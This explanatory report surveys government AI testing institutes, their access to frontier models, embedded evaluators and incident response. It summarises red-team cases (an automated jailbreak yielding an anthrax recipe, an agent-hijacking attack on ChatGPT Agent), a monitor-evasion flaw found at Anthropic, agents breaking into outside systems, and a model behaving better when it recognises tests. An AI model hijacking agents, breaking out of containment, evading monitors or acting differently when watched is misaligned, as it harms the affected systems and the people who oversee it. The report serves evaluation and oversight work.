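# Government testing of AI models during development: staff, methods, incident response and independence

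## What is a government AI testing programme?

A government AI testing programme is a team of technical specialists who work for the state and measure what the most capable AI models can do and how they might cause harm. They do much of this work before the public can use a model. Britain and the United States announced the first such teams in 2023. The British team is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American team is part of the Commerce Department and has been renamed twice.

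These programmes test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody can list in advance everything it might be useful for. Developers are the companies that train frontier models and decide on their release, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

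### From training to release

Training starts with a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (the weights) that turn an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into a prediction of what comes next. Developers run huge amounts of text, code and images through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions slightly. A training run for a frontier model uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers do not program the model's abilities by hand. They can forecast roughly how good its predictions will become, but they find out what it can do largely by trying it.

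Engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during a training run. Their usual purpose is to let a run that crashes restart from the last checkpoint, but each one is also a working model that someone can load and test while training continues.

After this process, a network does little except continue the text it receives. To turn it into a product, the developer trains it further with examples of good answers, rewards for answers that people or other models rate highly, and tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that runs correctly. The model also learns to decline certain requests in this phase. Its abilities can change a good deal during this training, so a test of an early checkpoint may understate what the finished model can do.

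Internal deployment usually comes next. The developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside has it, and outsiders may not know it exists. In some cases, the developer then makes a limited release to selected customers, partners or testers. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026, it withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

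Developers release models to the public in one of two ways. Most American developers keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model through an app or a paid connection, so they can change or withdraw it later. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and no one can recall a model released this way. The stages of development and release overlap, since a developer may train a model further while its staff already use it, and a released model often becomes the starting point for the next one.

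### Safeguards and the two kinds of test

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use of a released model. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they use filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. They also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and restrict who may use the riskier functions.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In one UK AISI evaluation, the model attempts a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Testers often use a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model from which the developer has removed some or all of the protections, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure.

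A red team attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses, and the safeguards are a main target. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026 describes four UK AISI specialists trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. It refused their direct questions, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. A result like that is evidence about how strong the safeguards are. It takes a capability evaluation to assess whether the recipe would have worked and whether it would have helped someone who could not have found it elsewhere.

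### Testers, regulators and auditors

Most of these institutes are testers, though people often describe them as AI regulators. A tester measures something and reports the result. A regulator sets rules and enforces them, with fines or bans if necessary. An auditor checks whether a company has kept to an existing standard, which may be a law, a technical norm or the company's own published policy.

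In US car safety, one agency does two of these jobs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and also sets the national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. No American body does the same for frontier models.

UK AISI tests models and passes its findings to the developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards before wider release. It does not approve or ban models, as the newspaper Eastern Eye explained in 2026. Any influence it has comes from its findings and from the ministers and officials who read them.

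The American centre also tests AI models, but it has a wider remit. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre's staff also assess foreign rivals' AI systems, including for possible hidden backdoors, and have assessed GLM-5.2. They help industry write voluntary standards and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

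The European Union's AI Office is the clearest example of a regulator. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models and, under the Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Its checks on developers' compliance are close to audits, but it can also impose penalties. None of the main national institutes is an auditor in the strict sense, because an audit needs a settled standard, and for many of the dangers they test for there is still no agreement on what result is acceptable.

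### What a programme consists of

A working programme has three parts. The first is technical staff who can run a frontier model, build tests for it and recognise a misleading result, and specialists in fields such as virology or network security who can tell whether an answer is dangerous. Without such staff, a government can only read what developers write about their own models. UK AISI has recruited staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

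The second part is testing, which the institutes are best known for. It includes the capability evaluations and red-team exercises already described, and studies of how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm.

The third function is incident response. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its authorised limits in a way that could. Someone in government has to learn of it, work out what the system did, and decide what to do next. This is the least settled of the three functions, and other agencies often handle part of it. Testers still have to be involved, because their own work can cause incidents. In July 2026, during a UK AISI exercise with open internet access, some models targeted real websites instead of the simulated ones, and the institute reported this to Britain's cyber security centre and its data protection regulator.

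### Where the idea came from

Two years before the institutes existed, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) urged governments to build their own capacity to measure AI systems and to repeat the measurements over time. Jess Whittlestone then worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Jack Clark at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models governments now test. They argued that officials learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which they considered slow and haphazard. As a precedent, they cited NIST's 2019 evaluation of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found significant differences in performance between demographic groups.

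Under their plan, the state would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, while universities and contractors did part of the work. They expected the effort to leave government with skilled staff who could also advise other departments. The plan included testing, and one of its suggested pilot projects was a rudimentary form of incident monitoring that would track concrete cases of harm caused by AI nationally.

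Whittlestone and Clark had commercially available systems in mind, and said in a footnote that they were not seeking more access for governments than an ordinary customer has. The later institutes, UK AISI and its American counterpart, went well beyond this by testing models before release. Most of the difficulties in running such a programme arise because only the developer can give the tester access to these models.

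The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the speed of progress had surprised even the company heads. That November he announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration announced an American institute of the same name that week and placed it within NIST. In November 2024, the US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco.

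### The changes of name

Both founding institutes dropped the word "safety" in 2025. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. His department confirmed it the same day in a press release, DSIT (2025), and called the change a reset. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute was still using the name at the end of November 2026, when Downing Street published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to the prime minister, Andy Burnham.

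The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and presented it as a move away from regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. The Department of Commerce kept the centre within NIST, which describes the institute as "re-established". The change seems to have been smaller in practice than the rhetoric suggested, since Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (May 2026) found the centre's core function largely unchanged.

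The next American renaming is harder to date. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order does not mention the centre, but the centre's new name very probably followed from it. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), carried the new term by 30 September, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) on 12 October. That autumn the centre had no permanent director, and its staff were informally reporting to the White House.

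### The main bodies

The table lists the British and American programmes under the names in use in late November 2026, and the others under the names their governments gave them at founding. The years are those of the public announcement or launch.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Parent department | Founded | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (at founding) | 2023 | Tests |
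| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Department of Commerce, through NIST | 2023 | Tests |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | Both |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | None; a network of research institutions | 2025 | Neither directly; member institutions test |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its IT promotion agency | 2024 | Tests, mainly through guides and methods |
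| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT, through a state research institute | 2024 | Tests |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with a university centre as host | 2024 | Tests |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | Tests and funds research |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 2025 | Research and testing tools, through partner institutions |
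| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced 2025, opened 2026 | Tests and advises regulators |

The parent department of Britain's AI Security Institute may have changed. In October 2026 the institute's website still described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That same month, the government published a speech by the AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

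In China and South Korea, other parts of government hold the power to regulate AI. In China this is chiefly the Cyberspace Administration, and in South Korea it is the science ministry itself. The testing bodies also do very different amounts of testing. Some mostly publish guidance on how others should evaluate a model, and few receive frontier models before release. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing.

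## Why would the state test models itself?

Developers do much of the testing of frontier models themselves, and they have advantages in doing it. Their engineers know what went into the training, can load any checkpoint and have enough chips to run a test thousands of times. They also have commercial reasons to find faults before their customers do. A few private organisations also test models. A government that builds its own team therefore has to explain what the team would add.

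### The developer's conflict of interest

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may have to delay a release, pay for better safeguards or fall behind a competitor. In 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, about half of them anonymously. They wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024).

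The incentive can distort results without anyone lying, because a company decides how hard to look for a danger, when to stop looking and what to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in September 2026 that although his company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took the remark as proof that a long report is not necessarily a complete one.

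Developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, so someone outside their control should do some of the testing. That tester could work for a charity or an audit firm rather than the state. Governments also have interests, such as attracting AI companies, that can put pressure on a state tester.

### Classified knowledge

To judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent, testers need to know which details are hard to find and which steps usually go wrong. Governments keep some of that knowledge secret, and a private evaluator can't get it simply by hiring a retired weapons scientist. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework lists classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence among the capabilities "that no private company can replicate".

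Public evidence for the argument is thin, partly because agencies don't publish secret tests. One of the better-documented successes of a state tester involved ordinary security skills. In July 2025, a team from CAISI, the American testing centre, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two new security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which feeds an AI agent hidden instructions in the material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

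OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the team's mix of expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents. A good private firm could assemble the same mix, so the case shows that a state team can be competent, but not that it needs secret information. The argument from secrecy is probably strongest for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where private testers have the least information.

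### Comparing rival companies

Each developer chooses its own tests, tools and settings, which makes it hard to compare companies' published results. A state team can put every model through the same test under the same conditions. It may also get versions with reduced safeguards that a company would hesitate to show a competitor.

In August 2025, the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's public models, for which both had relaxed some safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic's models declined up to 70 per cent of questions when they lacked reliable information, while two OpenAI models attempted far more and made up more answers. But Anthropic did not get to test GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access, alleging that OpenAI had broken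 its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes, as iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reported.

A neutral private evaluator could make the same comparisons if every company gave it access, but the state can ask all of them at once and is harder to refuse.

### Preparing the state's own defences

Governments run tax systems, armed forces and often hospitals, and the public will blame them if the power grid fails. If a new model can find security flaws faster than engineers can fix them, officials need to know before attackers get that model or a similar one. When Anthropic held back Mythos in 2026, it was deciding who could fix their systems first. It gave access to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June, according to Fortune (2026).

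On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the American government a way to prepare. Security agencies set a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, and participating developers give the government access to models that exceed it up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The state can hardly delegate this preparation, since only it knows the weak points of its most sensitive networks. It could rely on others for much of the testing, but it still needs early access and enough staff with testing experience to tell a serious warning from marketing.

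### Private evaluators and auditors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do and investigates how they behave. AVERI, a newer nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes regular outside audits of developers. Groups like these can specialise, and they don't answer to a minister who might dislike a result.

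However, they work by invitation. In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, describes how a planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

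That candid account describes how dependence can affect a report even when the company makes no threat. Companies can also restrict publication by contract. Reuters saw one contract that lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. Information that a company considers a trade secret can also be evidence of risk.

The British and American institutes mostly test under voluntary agreements, so a company can refuse them access just as it can end METR's. It has more to lose by refusing a government, which buys its products and can pass laws. But a law could also give private auditors a right of access, as British company law does for financial auditors. The limits on invited evaluators are therefore a reason to require access by law, whether the tester is public or private.

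### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. They could see day-to-day practice, which a visiting tester with a copy of the model can't. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But in the United States those supervisors are officials with a legal right to examine the bank, so the comparison is a better argument for state evaluators than for evaluators invited by the company.

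Anthropic committed to the plan at once. By 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators got less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

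Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the plan, but the programme the company announced on 16 November was more limited. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, was to place six people inside the company for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI selects the employees they can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

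Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi objected that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of the original proposal. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

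Two companies made much the same promise within days of each other but gave very different access. Amodei did not want to leave the matter to goodwill. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators, testing and auditing among the principles he wanted Congress to write into law.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

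- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Large banks divide up risk control in a similar way. The companies could start without waiting for Congress, and OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors. But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate the terms. According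 to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

About a month later, researchers from 34 countries published an open letter saying voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted a new body to set safety standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, refused to sign because he thought recent incidents were mainly engineering mistakes.

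The outside auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls are working. A company could pass even a well-run audit without anyone outside it having measured whether its model can help to make a weapon. The state institutes specialise in that measurement.

### Objections to state testing

Government tests may add little if developers and private evaluators already run similar ones. CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent partly answers this objection, because it found flaws that OpenAI's own testing had missed. It is also normal in science for a second team to repeat an important measurement. The objection is stronger when a small state team spends its time on public tests that anyone can run, and weaker when it tests models for weapons risks.

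Testing before release can delay a model, and a month matters in an industry where a lead over competitors may last only a few months. An earlier draft of Trump's order requested 90 days of access before release. He put off signing it after industry pushback, including from the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026). The version he signed requests up to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presented the change as a concession to business, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. Testers can shorten the delay by starting while the developer is still training the model, although they then have to repeat some tests on the finished version.

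Government testing can give false assurance, because a model can pass and still be dangerous, and people may trust an official result more than a company's. In 2025 UK AISI and Apollo both found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and that it generally behaved unusually well when it recognised one. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model showed this awareness about 13 per cent of the time in one set of tests. Private testers have the same problem, and in this case a state tester helped to expose it. This risk is a good reason for governments to publish what they measured and how, and to avoid anything that looks like a seal of approval.

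Each additional group with access to an unreleased model increases the risk that the model, or the trade secrets behind it, will leak. Companies have the same fear about private evaluators. Reuters reported that they had discussed having employees watch embedded evaluation teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Governments have experience guarding secrets, and American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but governments also suffer serious breaches. The best protection is to let officials test a model on the developer's computers, so that they never hold a copy.

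**Political use.** A government could use its access to reward friendly companies, punish others or put pressure on an ally. TVN24 reported that the Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving models to UK AISI, then lifted the block in autumn 2026. Whatever the reason, the episode shows that a government can use access to models as leverage. Published criteria and several separate testers would make abuse easier to spot but would not prevent it, and of the five objections this one has the weakest reply.

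### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes a middle course for the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, both help set the threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities and decide which models pass it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

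Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts and have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies concerned. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The American government already approves cloud computing services this way, with outside assessors examining a service and officials deciding whether to authorise it.

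The extra step would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. The plan addresses the secrecy argument better than embedded evaluators do, and it separates the people who measure from the people who decide. It does less to address political pressure, because the centres would be independent of the developers but rely on the Defense Department for funding.

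### Cars, drugs and aircraft

In the US, car manufacturers certify for themselves that new cars meet federal standards and don't need government approval before selling them. The road safety agency checks some cars later and can order a recall. For its crash ratings, it buys cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't pick the car or refuse the test. A government can test an AI model in much the same way if anyone can download its weights, but it can't do this with an unreleased model.

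Drug manufacturers pay for and run their own clinical trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does little of the testing itself, but it can stop a trial before it begins, inspect trial sites and re-analyse the patient data before deciding whether to approve the drug. An AI agency could likewise leave testing to developers while prescribing the tests and demanding complete records. This would be riskier than it is for drugs because the incentives differ. A drug company has to prove that its product works, so a careless trial usually hurts its case, whereas a careless capability evaluation finds fewer dangerous abilities and makes the model look safer.

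According to The Decoder, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called in June 2026 for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and for a government agency able to block dangerous models, and pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as an example. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who check designs for the agency while the manufacturer pays their wages.

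The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail when a regulator relies on the manufacturer's staff. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. An international panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's certification proposals independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did the FAA's work.

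In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee added that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf knew this and did not tell the agency. Congress kept the system of delegation but tightened it that December, giving the FAA more say over who may act for it.

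The FAA had legal powers that the British and American AI testers lack, but it still missed the danger because it relied on the manufacturer to explain which parts of the design mattered. An AI agency that only reviewed developers' test reports would depend on the developers in a similar way. This is a reason for the state to employ some testers itself, even if private organisations do most of the testing.

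The comparison with aviation is limited because AI testing lacks similar standards. Aviation engineers have an agreed limit for catastrophic failures, roughly one in a billion flight hours, and decades of accident records to check their methods against. AI testers have no accepted limit for most of the dangers they study, and few disasters to learn from. Unlike an aircraft, which has one main job, a frontier model has countless uses. It may also behave better when it is being tested, some people will deliberately try to misuse it, and its developer may replace it within months.

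## When in development can government testers step in, and what access do they need?

The value of a government test depends on when the testers first get the model and how much of it they can examine. Testing early gives the developer time to act on the results, but the model is still unfinished. If the testers wait until it is close to the final product, their results will better reflect what is released, but the developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

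### Entry points

The table lists the stages at which testers could step in. The last column covers only what governments and companies have made public.

| Stage | What a tester can learn | What the developer can still change cheaply | Government testing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The size of the run, the data, the security around it and the tests the developer intends to do | Nearly everything | None known |
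| Checkpoints | Early signs of dangerous knowledge, and how fast an ability is growing | The data for the rest of the run, and security | Possible under Executive Order 14409; no public example |
| Further training | What the model can do with tools, and how it behaves | Training tasks, refusals and the model's permissions | American and British tests of nearly finished versions |
| Internal deployment | What staff let the model do, and whether monitoring catches mistakes | Permissions and monitoring | American tests of some unreleased models; no known checks of how staff use them |
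| Early release to partners | How the model and its safeguards work together | Filters, customer lists and the date of wider release | American and British tests |
| Public release | How the product behaves for ordinary users, and how people misuse it | Filters and account rules, but little if anyone can download the weights | American and British tests |
| Later updates | Whether new training or tools have added a danger | The update itself, before it goes out | Possible under the American agreements |

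At the planning stage there is no model to run, so testers could only read the plans and inspect the developer's security. None of the national institutes seems to do this routinely. Instead, on 16 October 2026, the American testing centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a company should start or resume a training run only if its own senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and it should work with outside evaluators to assess its controls and monitoring.

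Testers can run a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. If a checkpoint correctly answers questions about pathogens that the previous one got wrong, the developer can still remove some data from the rest of the training run or guard the weights more closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed evaluations during training as well as after it, partly to find threats sooner.

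Executive Order 14409 could allow government testing during development, since it lets developers ask the government whether a model "under development" passes the classified cyber threshold (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It is unclear how early officials would get involved. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

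A government that orders a model for its own use can insist on early tests. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that the American military and intelligence agencies first test such models in isolation, while they are still in development. Testers would check whether a model schemes, meaning it covertly works against its operators, and whether the agencies' controls would still work if it did. Only models that seemed reliable would go on to trials in real operations. Those trials could give classified information to a model that turns out to be untrustworthy, so the paper suggests starting in unclassified settings.

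### What an early test cannot show

An early test can't show that the finished model is safe. Later training may add abilities, and testers can't measure how well most of the refusals and filters work because they don't exist yet. Performance also depends on "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. Better scaffolding can raise performance a good deal even if the model stays the same, so a checkpoint that fails to carry out a simulated network attack in March might succeed in May.

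This makes an early test more informative when it finds a dangerous ability than when it doesn't. If a half-trained model can already do something dangerous, the finished one probably can too, although later training can occasionally weaken an ability.

The same problem affects tests just before release, to a lesser degree. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may change significantly during a test of 20 working days, so the version testers examined may differ too much from the one the public gets. Testers need to know exactly which version they have, and need time to repeat their most important tests on the final one.

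### Why a test just before release can come too late

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally before release. Staff may let one model train or monitor others, and an agent with those permissions can do damage before any customer has used it. Models can also do damage during training, because developers now train many of them by letting them run code and use tools. If engineers make a mistake with the sealed environment where this happens, the model may reach the internet.

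OpenAI models in internal testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and models in cybersecurity tests at Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces such incidents partly to weak containment and monitoring inside the companies. Testing the models alone would probably have missed those weaknesses, even if it had been done before the incidents.

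METR found a weakness of this kind at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A government team that only sends prompts to a model from its own offices would have had little chance of finding it.

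So far, governments learn about developers' internal use of their models mainly from company reports. Under California's SB 53, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that officials still know too little to measure or govern these risks. It proposes specific disclosures that companies could include in public documents and in confidential reports under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act.

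Some existing laws may already apply to AI use inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from Apollo Research, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most of them used "deploy" in a way that could cover such use. Whether they do depends on how regulators and courts read the word, and a right to regulate internal use would not by itself give government testers access.

### Kinds of access

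Testers who start early may still get very little access to the model. In software testing, black-box access means using a system without seeing inside it, white-box access means seeing everything, and grey-box access falls in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied these terms to AI and added "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and other information about how the developer built and uses the model.

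Testers with ordinary query access type in prompts and read the answers, so they see the product much as customers will. But they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. If the company limits the number of queries, they may also collect too few answers for reliable statistics.

A reduced-safeguard version deals with the first problem. The developer may supply a model it never trained to refuse, or let the testers switch the filters off. The testers can then run the same test with and without safeguards to measure what the model can do and how much the safeguards prevent.

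Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it helps testers tell whether a model can't do a task, is refusing, or is deliberately underperforming, although the written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Logs record what an agent did, but a large incident can produce more logs than people can read. METR and Redwood had to leave much of their analysis at OpenAI to AI agents that were often unreliable.

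Testers can also ask for log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or part of a word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This works best for short, fixed answers, since a long set of instructions can be worded in countless ways.

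Testers who can retrain a model can look for hidden abilities. After a little more training on the testers' own examples, the model may do things it previously refused to do or did badly. This gives a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do if the developer lets them adapt the model.

Full access to the weights also lets testers see activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt, and gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output. Gradients point an attacker towards the prompt changes most likely to break the safeguards, which the attacker would otherwise have to guess. Activations may help testers detect a model that is hiding an ability. Testers don't need their own copy of the weights for this. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, they can run any procedure on the model but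 cannot copy it.

Testers can learn things from the developer's documents that they can't learn from the model itself. A high score means little if the developer trained the model on the test questions, and testers can check this only if they know what was in the training data. Reports of the developer's own safety tests show what its staff have already tested and which weaknesses they know about.

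### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests are too limited for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model can receive, and their choice of prompts shapes the result. Such tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the flaw. Casper and colleagues called a claim Google made to the European Union in 2021 unsubstantiated. Google had said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

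*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats black-box access as the minimum but gives better reasons for it. Testers can use the same test on systems with very different designs and see how the actual system behaves. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when testers need more access.

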